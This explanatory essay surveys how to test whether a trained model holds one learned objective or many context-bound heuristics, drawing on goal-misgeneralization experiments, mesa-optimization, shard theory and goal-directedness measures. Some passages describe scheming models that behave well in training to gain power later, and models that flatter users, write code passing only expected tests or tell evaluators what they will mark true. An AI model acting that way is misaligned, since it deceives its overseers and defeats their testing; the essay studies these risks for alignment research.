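# How to test whether a trained model has one learned objective or many context-bound heuristics

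## What is the difference between one learned objective and many context-bound heuristics?

Developers train a neural network by choosing a training signal and running an automatic procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs score well on that signal. A network that scores well may have learned one objective that it pursues in every situation, or many habits that each operate only in the kind of situation where training rewarded them. The two kinds of network can behave the same way throughout training but differently in new situations. AI safety researchers disagree about which kind training tends to produce.

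### The mouse and the cheese

A simple computer game illustrates most of the terms. A neural network steers a mouse through a maze. At each step, it receives a picture of the maze and picks a move. Its *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to the action it takes. The developers program the game to give a *reward*, which is a number, when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. The training method, reinforcement learning, then makes the choices that led to reward more likely. The *intended goal*, which the reward was meant to teach, is "get the cheese".

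Now suppose that the walls change from one training maze to the next, but the cheese always lies near the top-right corner. These mazes, together with the probability of each one appearing, make up the *training distribution*. During training, a mouse that heads for the corner earns almost as much reward as one that heads for the cheese. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, meaning a goal that differs from the intended one but earned high reward in training because the two coincided there. If the developers then test the mouse in mazes where the cheese can lie anywhere, they have introduced a *distribution shift*, and the new mazes are *out-of-distribution*.

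In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built a version of this game with the cheese always exactly in the corner. After the shift, their mouse ran to the corner and ignored the cheese. They call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent after a distribution shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A mouse that got stuck against walls in the new mazes would have lost its capability, which is a different failure.

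Their formal definition sets two explanations of the mouse's path, written τ, against each other:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first line is the probability of the path if the mouse is an agent pursuing some reward function R. To compute it, we multiply the probability of the path for an agent pursuing each candidate R by how plausible that R seemed beforehand (η_agt), then add up the results. The second line does the same for "devices", policies d that no goal has shaped. Goal misgeneralization has occurred when test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over the paths the policy takes in the test environment.

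That definition covers one test environment at a time. A mouse could meet it in one set of mazes, where it counts as goal-directed toward the corner, and still count as goal-directed toward the cheese in another set. So an instance of goal misgeneralization shows that a policy looks goal-directed in some environment, but not whether it pursues the same goal in all of them.

### Two hypotheses and the cases between them

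A *unified objective* is one goal, or one fixed trade-off among goals, that explains a model's behaviour in all contexts, including new ones. A *context-bound heuristic* is a learned rule or drive that is active only in situations like those in which training reinforced it. The two hypotheses are that a model's behaviour comes from a unified objective or from many context-bound heuristics.

A claim that a model has one learned objective has to cover new situations, because any behaviour fits some objective after the fact. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with a bottle cap. An objective that assigns 1 to exactly what the cap does and 0 to anything else makes the cap a perfect optimizer, but we learn nothing about bottle caps from it. The proposed objective therefore has to be written down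 before the new situation arises, and it has to be much shorter than a list of everything the model has done.

Several goals can form one objective if their weights stay fixed. For example, a hypothetical mouse might value cheese at 10 and the corner at 4, minus 1 for every step, in a game that ends when it reaches either. If the cheese is 3 steps away and the corner is 8, the cheese is worth 7 overall and the corner −4, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 12 steps away and the corner is 2, the cheese is worth −2 and the corner 2, so it goes to the corner. The same three numbers explain both choices and would predict its choice in any new maze, even though an observer who saw only the destinations might conclude that the mouse has two separate drives.

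The weights might instead depend on the context. Say the same cheese, at the same distance, is worth 10 to the mouse in mazes with wide corridors and 1 in mazes with narrow ones. No single set of weights then fits. One could revise the description to say that the mouse values "cheese in wide corridors", which is reasonable for a single exception. If every new batch of mazes requires another revision, the supposed objective, like the bottle cap's, only redescribes behavior. There is no sharp line between these cases, which is one reason the argument has gone on so long.

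The extreme case of context-bound heuristics is a set of habits that represents no goal. A mouse that goes up when the way is open and otherwise goes right will reach the top-right corner of many mazes without representing the corner. If a wall blocks its usual route, it may stand there pushing, whereas a mouse that represented the corner as its destination would go around. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls systems "sphex-ish" if their apparent pursuit of a goal rests on brittle rules like these. The name comes from a digger wasp known for its rigid routines. He contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which general reasoning machinery serves a goal stored in one place, with "messy" goal-directedness, which emerges from a tangle of locally active heuristics, impulses and desires. He treats the contrast as a spectrum and puts humans somewhere in the middle. For example,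 a person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but will also grab a cookie when walking past the jar, despite not wanting one a minute earlier.

### Planning is a separate question

Having one objective is not necessarily the same as planning ahead. Hubinger and colleagues come close to equating the two when they define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so it can't be determined from behaviour alone. They assume that such search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

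A program can serve one objective without planning. As Hubinger and colleagues note, tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, and a program that followed them would serve the same aim in every position without looking a move ahead. Similarly, training can work out a mouse's best move toward the cheese for each kind of position, so that the network controlling the mouse only has to react at run time. The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes a small game-playing agent of roughly this type. Its investigators found reflexes that depended on a goal and could be partly redirected to another goal, but they found no long-range reasoning toward one.

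A network can also plan without having a single objective. A mouse might search for the shortest route to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another, because something in the second maze activated a different drive. Its planner then serves whichever drive is active. Showing that a network plans therefore reveals little about how many objectives it has, unless researchers also check what it plans toward in several settings.

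### Who expects which, and why

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument for learned optimizers. They call a trained network that itself runs a search a *mesa-optimizer* and the objective inside it the *mesa-objective*. Training can put its effort into tuning rules in advance or into building a network that searches when it runs, and they compare the two with a toy model. There are N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search at run time costs f(x) of that total, and the remainder spreads over all N situations. Training then favours the x that maximizes

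(P − f(x)) / N + x

As a made-up example, suppose training can supply P = 1,000 bits of optimization, and building in 10 bits of run-time search uses up 100 of them. With 5 kinds of situation, tuned rules alone give each kind 200 bits, while a searching network gives each 190 (180 from tuning and 10 from search). With 50 kinds, rules alone give 20 and the searching network gives 28. More kinds of situation favour search because tuning is divided among all of them, while run-time search works only on the current one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* adds that a search procedure can be a compressed form of a very complicated policy, which matters if training prefers simple networks.

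In the same analysis, Hubinger and colleagues expect a network of highly tuned heuristics when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, because most of the optimizing would then happen in training. A penalty on running time also favors heuristics. Their model assumes a single objective without showing that there is one, since an x-bit search might serve a different objective in each of the N situations.

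Thane Ruthenis tries to close that gap in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent whose whole intelligence serves one fixed final goal. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) had criticized this picture as a model of advanced AI. Ruthenis replies that any proxy, or any bundle of heuristics that jointly approximates the rewarded goal, will diverge from that goal in at least one environment. If training covers enough environments, it corrects each such failure, and only an agent that explicitly pursues the rewarded goal needs no further correction. Ruthenis adds that when resources are scarce, any other goal is a distraction that reduces reward, so training removes it as well.

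Ruthenis concedes that heuristics are often faster and just as good, that bundles of them are a real stage in an agent's development, and that the process may stop halfway, as he thinks it did in humans. A commenter on the essay raised the harder objection that a smart wrapper-mind with some other goal could earn just as much reward in training as one with the rewarded goal, so selection by reward would not favor either. And if the answer to every counterexample is that training was not diverse enough, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. Ruthenis then restated his view, arguing that in a rich enough environment no finite memory can hold all the heuristics an agent needs, so the agent must contain something that generates new ones, and training will aim this generator roughly at the rewarded goal. He was ambivalent about whether the generator would be a fixed wrapper or would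 emerge from many interacting drives. This gives up much of his original claim about structure but keeps the claim that the aim stays the same from one context to the next, which experiments can address.

Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse got better at finding cheese in fully random mazes, as Ruthenis would expect from the diversity argument. But it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, well past the point where the proxy stopped being perfect.

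Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory starts from how reinforcement works and comes close to the many-heuristics view. It describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have formed and particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to spend time with the friend, and those thoughts come to steer later choices in similar circumstances. The theory also covers artificial networks. According to LessWrong's entry on *Shard Theory*, when a shard leads to reinforcement, the circuits behind it are strengthened, so it is more likely to trigger again on similar inputs.

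The best argument for shard theory is that the update is local. Reward strengthens whatever computation was active when it arrived, and nothing in that step requires drives active in different contexts to agree. Shards can still be sophisticated. According to the LessWrong entry, they may be capable enough to model as parties negotiating with each other. If they always reached the same bargain, the result would be a fixed trade-off, which is a unified objective by the definition above. The theory therefore fits the context-bound hypothesis only to the extent that the balance between shards shifts with the situation.

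The "bag of heuristics" view is often discussed alongside this question, but it concerns how a network computes an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules in individual neurons, such as one that responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. The best reason to take the view seriously is that these models learned no general procedure even for arithmetic, which has short, exact algorithms, so it is fair to doubt that networks learn one for pursuing goals. However, a calculator built from thousands of narrow rules can give the right total in every context, and someone predicting its behaviour could treat it as having one aim. Enough small rules can imitate any function, so showing that a network consists of them cannot by itself rule out a unified objective.

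Carlsmith's middle position is probably the safest starting point. Needing to adapt across many environments favours explicit reasoning toward goals, while needing to act fast within a narrow range favours local rules. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts would mislead the trader in cryptocurrency. Real models face both pressures with limited resources, so Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman systems to remain messy to some degree.

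### What turns on the answer

Suppose a model tells customers the truth about refunds in thousands of trials. If it does so because of a unified objective that includes honesty, the trials are also evidence about how it will write a research summary or negotiate a contract. If it does so because of a habit tied to customer service, they are evidence only about customer service, and the developer needs fresh tests for each of the other jobs. Likewise, a lie in one setting is a warning about every setting if the model has a unified objective, but may be a local fault if it has many context-bound heuristics. Carlsmith imagines an agnostic who declines to choose between these hypotheses and says only that the model is a policy that gets high reward on its training distribution. This agnostic has no grounds for predicting the model's behavior outside that distribution.

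A unified objective makes a model's behaviour predictable only to someone who has identified the objective correctly. Carlsmith worries most about the schemer, a model that behaves well in training because it has calculated that doing so will bring it power later. A schemer can have a perfectly unified objective, and its good record in tests would not help predict what it does after the tests end. Carlsmith suspects that scheming takes a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does, because a schemer's good behaviour has to depend on the calculation and cannot be entirely habit. Evidence for context-bound heuristics would therefore lower the odds of scheming, but it would also leave developers with less basis for predicting behaviour in settings they had not tried. It would not show that a model was safe, since, as Carlsmith points out, humans are messy in the same way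 and some of them seek power.

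## What observations could tell the two apart?

### Many motives earn the same reward

Reward depends only on what a model does, so two models that do the same thing for different reasons earn the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris built their behavioral selection model (2025) around this fact to describe which motives a model is likely to have after training. They start from the idea that a pattern of thinking survives training if the behaviour it produces helps it survive. At least three kinds of pattern meet this condition. A *fitness-seeker* pursues reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Carlsmith's *schemer* earns reward only as a means to later power. A *kludge* has a collection of narrower aims that earned reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the tests it expects.

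The fitness-seeker and the schemer have unified objectives, while the kludge is close to a set of context-bound heuristics. If there is one best way to behave in training, the best version of each will behave that way. Both hypotheses therefore predict a perfect training record.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, faces the same difficulty. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016 between two sources of ambiguity. Some reward functions are the same goal written in different ways. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no choice, so this ambiguity is harmless. Others are different goals that lead to the same actions in every situation the observer has seen, like the cheese and the corner when the cheese always lies in the corner. To tell two such goals apart, the observer has to find a situation in which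 they lead to different actions, and by definition at least one exists.

A test has to use situations in which the candidate motives lead to different actions, and developers can't always do that during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but they have no measurements of sunshine. One possible AI reports what it believes, and another gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. The two give the same answers wherever the evaluators' judgments are correct. The paper proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee that training produces the honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Both AIs have a single aim, so the theorem doesn't settle how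 many aims training produces, but it does show that better feedback on the same situations would not remove the ambiguity.

### Even a known goal leaves choices open

Even if an observer knows an agent's goal and the agent pursues it perfectly, the agent's behaviour in training may not determine what it does after a distribution shift, because that also depends on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much the observer can infer. They assume that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect that correctly predicts the results of each action in the training environment, and that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

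Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. About 40% of patients have a particular blood-pressure condition, and in those patients treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which gives everyone the condition. The training records don't show how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure, so treatment 1 may not be the better choice, even though it worked better in patients who already had the condition. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models that both fit the records exactly. After the change, the first model implies that treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. The second implies that treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Two AIs with the same goal and the same training records would therefore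 choose differently if they had learned different models.

They also calculate the worst case. In this simple setting, where the AI learns nothing about a patient before choosing, the smallest advantage that action a could have over action b once everyone has condition z is

P_a(z, success) + P_b(z, failure) − 1

P_a(z, success) is the share of all training cases treated with a in which the condition was present and the treatment worked. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, this gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. In the other direction, it gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out action b if the result were positive, but both results are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. Each share is at most the frequency of the condition, so if the treatments don't affect that frequency, the two shares can sum to more than 1 only when the condition was present in more than half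 of the training cases. For a shift to a rarer condition, the observer can't rule out either treatment using records from one environment.

Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds are tighter when the observer has records from several environments, each changed in a different known way. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, no record of past behaviour rules out any action. They also consider an agent that has learned a proxy for the utility the observer can see. If at least 90% of real successes also count as successes under the proxy, the two worst cases fall to −0.64 and −0.82. With no known link between proxy and utility, both fall to −1, the least informative value possible.

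These theorems assume a single utility function, so even if the unified hypothesis is true, it predicts little by itself. A change in behaviour after a shift therefore isn't automatically evidence for context-bound heuristics, since an agent with one goal may have changed its belief about how to reach it. The cleanest tests are those where beliefs matter least, such as a maze in which the mouse can see the cheese, the corner and the path to each.

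### Agents and devices

An observer who doesn't know the goal can first ask whether the behaviour looks goal-directed at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this question into a calculation, which Langosco and colleagues later used in their definition of goal misgeneralization. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by what it seems to want. A falling stone is easier to explain by physics, because anyone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights.

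A *device*, in their formalism, is a table of reactions. In their gridworld, a game played on a grid of squares, the table has 24 entries, one for each combination of what is in front of the system and which way it last moved. An *agent* has a goal and an error rate ε. At each step it takes one of the best actions toward its goal with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε beforehand, Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If T is the number of steps and T⁺ the number of steps on which the system took a best action, the probability of the path for a given goal is

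∏ (1 / number of best actions) × ∏ (1 / number of other actions) × 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)]

The first product runs over the steps where the system takes a best action, the second runs over its mistakes, and C(T, T⁺) counts the possible orders of the two kinds of step. For example, suppose a path has ten steps with four possible moves at each, one of which is best. The formula gives the path a probability of 1/11 if the system makes no mistakes and 1/330 if it makes one. A system that moves at random would produce either path with a probability of about one in a million.

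Averaging over the possible goals gives the p_agt(τ) of that definition, and averaging over the possible tables gives p_dev(τ). With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. They report −ln of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. A system that went straight to a balloon scored 11.3 as an agent and 18.2 as a device. Another took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the agent explanation was still better, at 72.0 against 83.5. A system that turned whenever it met a wall scored 45.6 as an agent and 20.1 as a device, although an onlooker might think it wanted to avoid walls.

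Langosco and colleagues applied the method to a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted the paths instead of taking them from a trained network, so the results test the method rather than any network. One type of path goes to a fixed goal, as in training. Another goes to that same square after the goal has moved, which imitates goal misgeneralization. A third, called "robust", goes to the goal wherever it is. The last type imitates a system that has memorized one route. It starts somewhere unfamiliar and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses the old route, which it then follows.

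| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized route, new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method distinguishes a loss of capability from competent pursuit of the wrong goal, as intended. It gives the misgeneralizing path and the robust path the same probability because it measures whether there is a goal, not which one.

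### One shared goal or a new one each time

The calculation averages over all possible goals separately for each path, so a mouse's score would not drop if it changed its goal from one maze to the next.

Orseau and colleagues encountered a version of this problem within a single path, where the system heads for one balloon and then turns toward another before reaching it. The system scored 92.1 as an agent with one fixed goal and 64.5 as a device, where lower is better. When they allowed the agent to switch goals along the way, with a small probability penalty for each switch, its score improved to 30.3. A tester who considered only fixed-goal agents and devices would therefore have called this system a device, even though the best explanation was an agent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues did not include goal switching in their calculation.

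The comparison that bears on unity has to take all the paths together. Let τ₁ to τₙ be the paths in n contexts, and let η(R) be how plausible each goal R seemed beforehand. We divide the probability of all the paths under one shared goal by their probability if each context has its own goal, drawn separately:

ratio = [Σ_R η(R) · ∏ᵢ p(τᵢ | R)] / [∏ᵢ Σ_R η(R) · p(τᵢ | R)]

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed destinations if the contexts share one goal, divided by their probability if each context has its own. A ratio above 1 favours a shared goal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are four equally plausible goals and that the system ends up at the same one in all five contexts tested. Suppose also that it reaches the goal it is pursuing 90% of the time and otherwise ends up at one of the other three with equal probability. If each context has its own independently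 chosen goal, every destination has probability 1/4, so this result has probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If the contexts share one goal, the probability is ¼ × (0.9⁵ + 3 × 0.033⁵), or about 0.148. The ratio is about 151.

| Destinations in five contexts | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All five the same | about 151 |
| Four the same, one different | about 5.6 |
| Three of one, two of another | about 0.2 |

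Someone who started at even odds would be over 99% sure of a shared goal after five matches. One exception weakens the evidence a great deal, and a three-to-two split favours separate goals by about five to one. The result also depends on competence. If the system reached its goal only 40% of the time, five matches would favour a shared goal by just 2.9 to one.

The ratio also depends on the list of candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues included "the goal, wherever it is" alongside every fixed square of the grid. Without that entry, a mouse that always finds the cheese would seem to pursue a different square in each maze, and its consistency would count in the ratio as evidence of separate goals.

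A more serious limitation is that "a separate goal for each context" is the weakest form of the rival hypothesis. Few people who expect context-bound heuristics think that a model has a new one for every maze. Suppose that in the three-to-two case, the model went to the cheese in three mazes with wide corridors and to the corner in two mazes with narrow ones. A hypothesis with one goal for wide mazes and another for narrow ones would score about 38 on the same scale, while a single shared goal would score 0.2. But there are 15 ways to divide five mazes into two groups. If the tester had no division in mind beforehand and averaged over all 15, the score would be only about 3. A tester who picked the best division after seeing the results and reported 38 would overstate the evidence more than tenfold.

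Habits that work in many settings are another problem. If the mouse that only goes up or right reaches the corner in all five mazes, it gets the full ratio of 151. Adding more mazes of the same kind only raises the ratio, because the habit works in all of them. A test can reveal the habit only if the shift makes it fail, as a wall across the usual route can.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

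The agents-and-devices method needs a prior over all the reactive rules a system might follow, which is hard to write down for anything larger than a gridworld. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues some utility function U than by guessing at random.

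To make predictions from U, they use the most random policy that achieves a given level of success at U, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the pursuit of U. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy approaches perfect pursuit. The score is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

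where π is the system's actual policy and π_β is the predicted one. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is a policy that also does so 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score doesn't change if someone rescales U, and it is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect.

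Success at an easy goal is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and widened the target from one square to four along each edge. The goal-directedness score for the true reward fell because more policies would have succeeded anyway. The score stayed high when a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the real one fitted its behaviour better. A tester who infers a goal this way may therefore infer one that is too specific, which would fail to predict behaviour in the next context even if the real goal had not changed.

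MEG, as defined, applies only to the situations in which it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals would still predict behaviour after a shift, while spurious ones would predict it only in the original setting, but they leave this to future work. MEG could be extended to test this by requiring one utility function to cover several contexts at once. A hypothetical mouse that always runs toward the cheese in wide corridors and away from it in narrow ones would score 0.69 in each when they are measured separately, because MEG counts consistent avoidance and consistent pursuit as equally goal-directed. With one utility function over cheese and one β for both kinds of corridor, the best prediction gives each direction equal probability, and the score drops to 0.

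However, if the tester also lets the utility function depend on corridor width, the function can reward the mouse for reaching cheese in wide corridors and for avoiding it in narrow ones. The score then returns to 0.69. The mouse's behavior hasn't changed, so whether it appears to have one goal depends on which variables the tester allowed.

### The objection that goals lie in the observer's description

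Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reflects the fit between a system and the framework chosen to describe it. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Its run doesn't show whether it would go after a replacement piece or still want the cheese in another grid. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it moves, and random wandering looks identical to determined pursuit.

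Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system is also unreliable, because different systems can realize the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against internal methods in general, since many of them read a network's activations as it runs, and raw weights may be much harder to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault.

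MacDermott and colleagues accept that the result depends on the description, and they treat their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. They note that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. The best reply to the objection is that testing for one objective or many heuristics means comparing two hypotheses. If the tester fixes one list of goals and contexts in advance for both, anyone can check which hypothesis better predicts the system's next choices. The figure of 151 depends on having four candidate goals, but observers with different lists would still agree on where the mouse went in the fifth maze.

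Most of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse describe experiments that could help here. A tester can swap the cheese and see whether the mouse follows the new piece, or move the mouse to another grid. Each time, one of two descriptions that had seemed interchangeable turns out to predict better. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, as long as researchers keep the assumptions in mind and apply them only in suitable settings. They are probably right that other agents make a setting less suitable, since a mouse competing with another mouse has to guess at the other's guesses, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Their objection does rule out an unqualified claim that a system has one goal. A tester can claim only that one goal from a stated list predicts the system's behaviour across a stated set of contexts better than a stated rival does.

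### What a discriminating test needs

A *discriminating test* is one for which the two hypotheses predict different results before anyone runs it. Many published results don't meet this standard, usually for one of four reasons.

Some tests never check competence. If the tester records only the outcome, a model that can't do the task in a new context looks much like one whose heuristic didn't fire or one with a different goal. One remedy is to offer each candidate goal by itself in the new context. If a mouse reaches the cheese when only the cheese is there, and reaches the corner when there is no cheese, it can do both. If it then chooses the corner when both are available, inability doesn't explain the choice. The same problem arises when a model misunderstands how the new environment works, as in the medical AI example.

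Before running the test, the tester should write down the candidate goals, any weights between them, and the choice each hypothesis predicts in each new context. Otherwise some objective will fit whatever the model does, just as a bottle cap can be described as having the goal of keeping water in the bottle.

The shifts should also be of different kinds. Fifty mazes from the same generator test little more than five do, because a habit that works in one will probably work in all. Moving the cheese, blocking the usual route, adding a second object and changing the colours would each break different habits. Langosco and colleagues changed a known feature of the environment in each of their coin, maze and key experiments, which is better than an unspecified change for the reasons Bellot and colleagues give.

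Finally, the rival hypothesis has to be specific enough to fail. "The model has many context-bound heuristics" is compatible with any result, because some heuristic can always account for what the model did. A testable version is "the mouse goes to the cheese in wide corridors and to the corner in narrow ones." With four destinations and the 90% success rate from the example above, the mouse would be 27 times as likely to go to the cheese as to the corner in a new maze with wide corridors, so one trip to the corner would count heavily against this hypothesis.

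## Do misgeneralizing agents pursue the same proxy in every changed environment?

Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization in platform games, mazes, 3D simulations and a language model. In most of these experiments, they changed one feature of the environment and recorded what the agent did. Several proxies usually explain the result equally well, and the agent might have pursued a different proxy after some other change.

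### The moved coin

The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

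An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it often, because the coin lies somewhere along the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved right, with or without jumping, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava probably explains the difference. The most convincing evidence that the agent ignores the coin is a single level in which it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. In another level, with monsters near the coin, the agent stayed stuck on the left. So "go right" can't completely describe what it does, but a fixed trade-off between moving right and avoiding danger might.

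Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent also ran to the end. According to an appendix, the average reward barely changed when they made the coin invisible as a control, which suggests that the agent had been hitting the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar control and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would. The coin may have weakly attracted that agent, but it was far from being its goal.

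Adding a little variety to training fixes most of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin somewhere in the last fifth of the level, and those agents found coins anywhere. These results don't show whether the first agent had one objective, because retraining produces a different network. They also don't show whether the new agent values coins everywhere or has the same drive to the right plus a second drive that operates when a coin is in view.

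The rate at which an agent collects coins can't show whether it pursues the same objective in every level or different objectives in different levels. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to compare pictures from the old levels with pictures from new ones, and it produced two reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent trained on the average of the two collected 65.42% of coins, compared with 59.13% for the original agent and 71.70% for an agent trained on the coin function alone. The reward for the first of these agents combined the two functions in the same way in every level, but an observer who saw only its score might easily guess that it pursued coins in some levels and not in others.

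### A wall that the agent can pass through

After the coin moves, the CoinRun agent's behavior still fits at least three descriptions: it moves right, it heads for the end of the level, or, as Langosco and colleagues point out, it heads for any tall wall that faces left. To distinguish moving right from heading for a wall, they tested the agent with an end wall it could walk through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back, while one that moves right should carry on. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

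This is a good model for a follow-up test because the agent had already shown that it could get through the levels, and changing the wall is quite different from moving the coin. The 114 repetitions make the result reliable, but they all involve the same kind of change.

The test doesn't show whether the agent has the goal of getting as far right as possible or a habit of pressing right and dealing with whatever is in front of it, because both descriptions predict that it will pass through the wall. A level where the only way forward starts with a long detour to the left would distinguish them, since an agent with the goal should take the detour and an agent with only the habit should get stuck.

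### When the critic disagrees with the actor

The network in these experiments has two outputs. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current picture. During training, the algorithm makes a move more likely if the result was better than the critic estimated. After training, the critic has no influence on the moves.

Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. The actor went through the wall anyway, so the critic's estimate and the actor's behaviour suggest different proxies.

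The network rates one place highest and moves to another, but this doesn't show that the actor has two goals. Someone who expects clean goal-directedness in Carlsmith's sense, with one goal stored in one place, might count the mismatch against a unified objective, since the actor and the critic share most of their layers. But a unified objective is one that explains a model's behaviour, and here the critic only makes forecasts. Its forecast was bad but reasonable given its training, where a wall just ahead meant that 10 points were about to arrive. Reaching the coin ended the level, so the critic had no experience of what lies beyond a wall.

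So the mismatch is not evidence against a unified objective in this agent, but it does show that a tester can't safely infer an agent's goal from its value estimates. The critic would matter more if training continued in the new levels, because its estimates would then change the actor. It would also matter in a system that searches ahead and picks the move with the highest estimated value.

### Keys in the inventory

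In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses one to open each chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth fetching. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward.

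Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent could also be following a fixed order, with keys first and chests afterwards, or giving every key a fixed value of its own. They changed only the ratio of keys to chests, which doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

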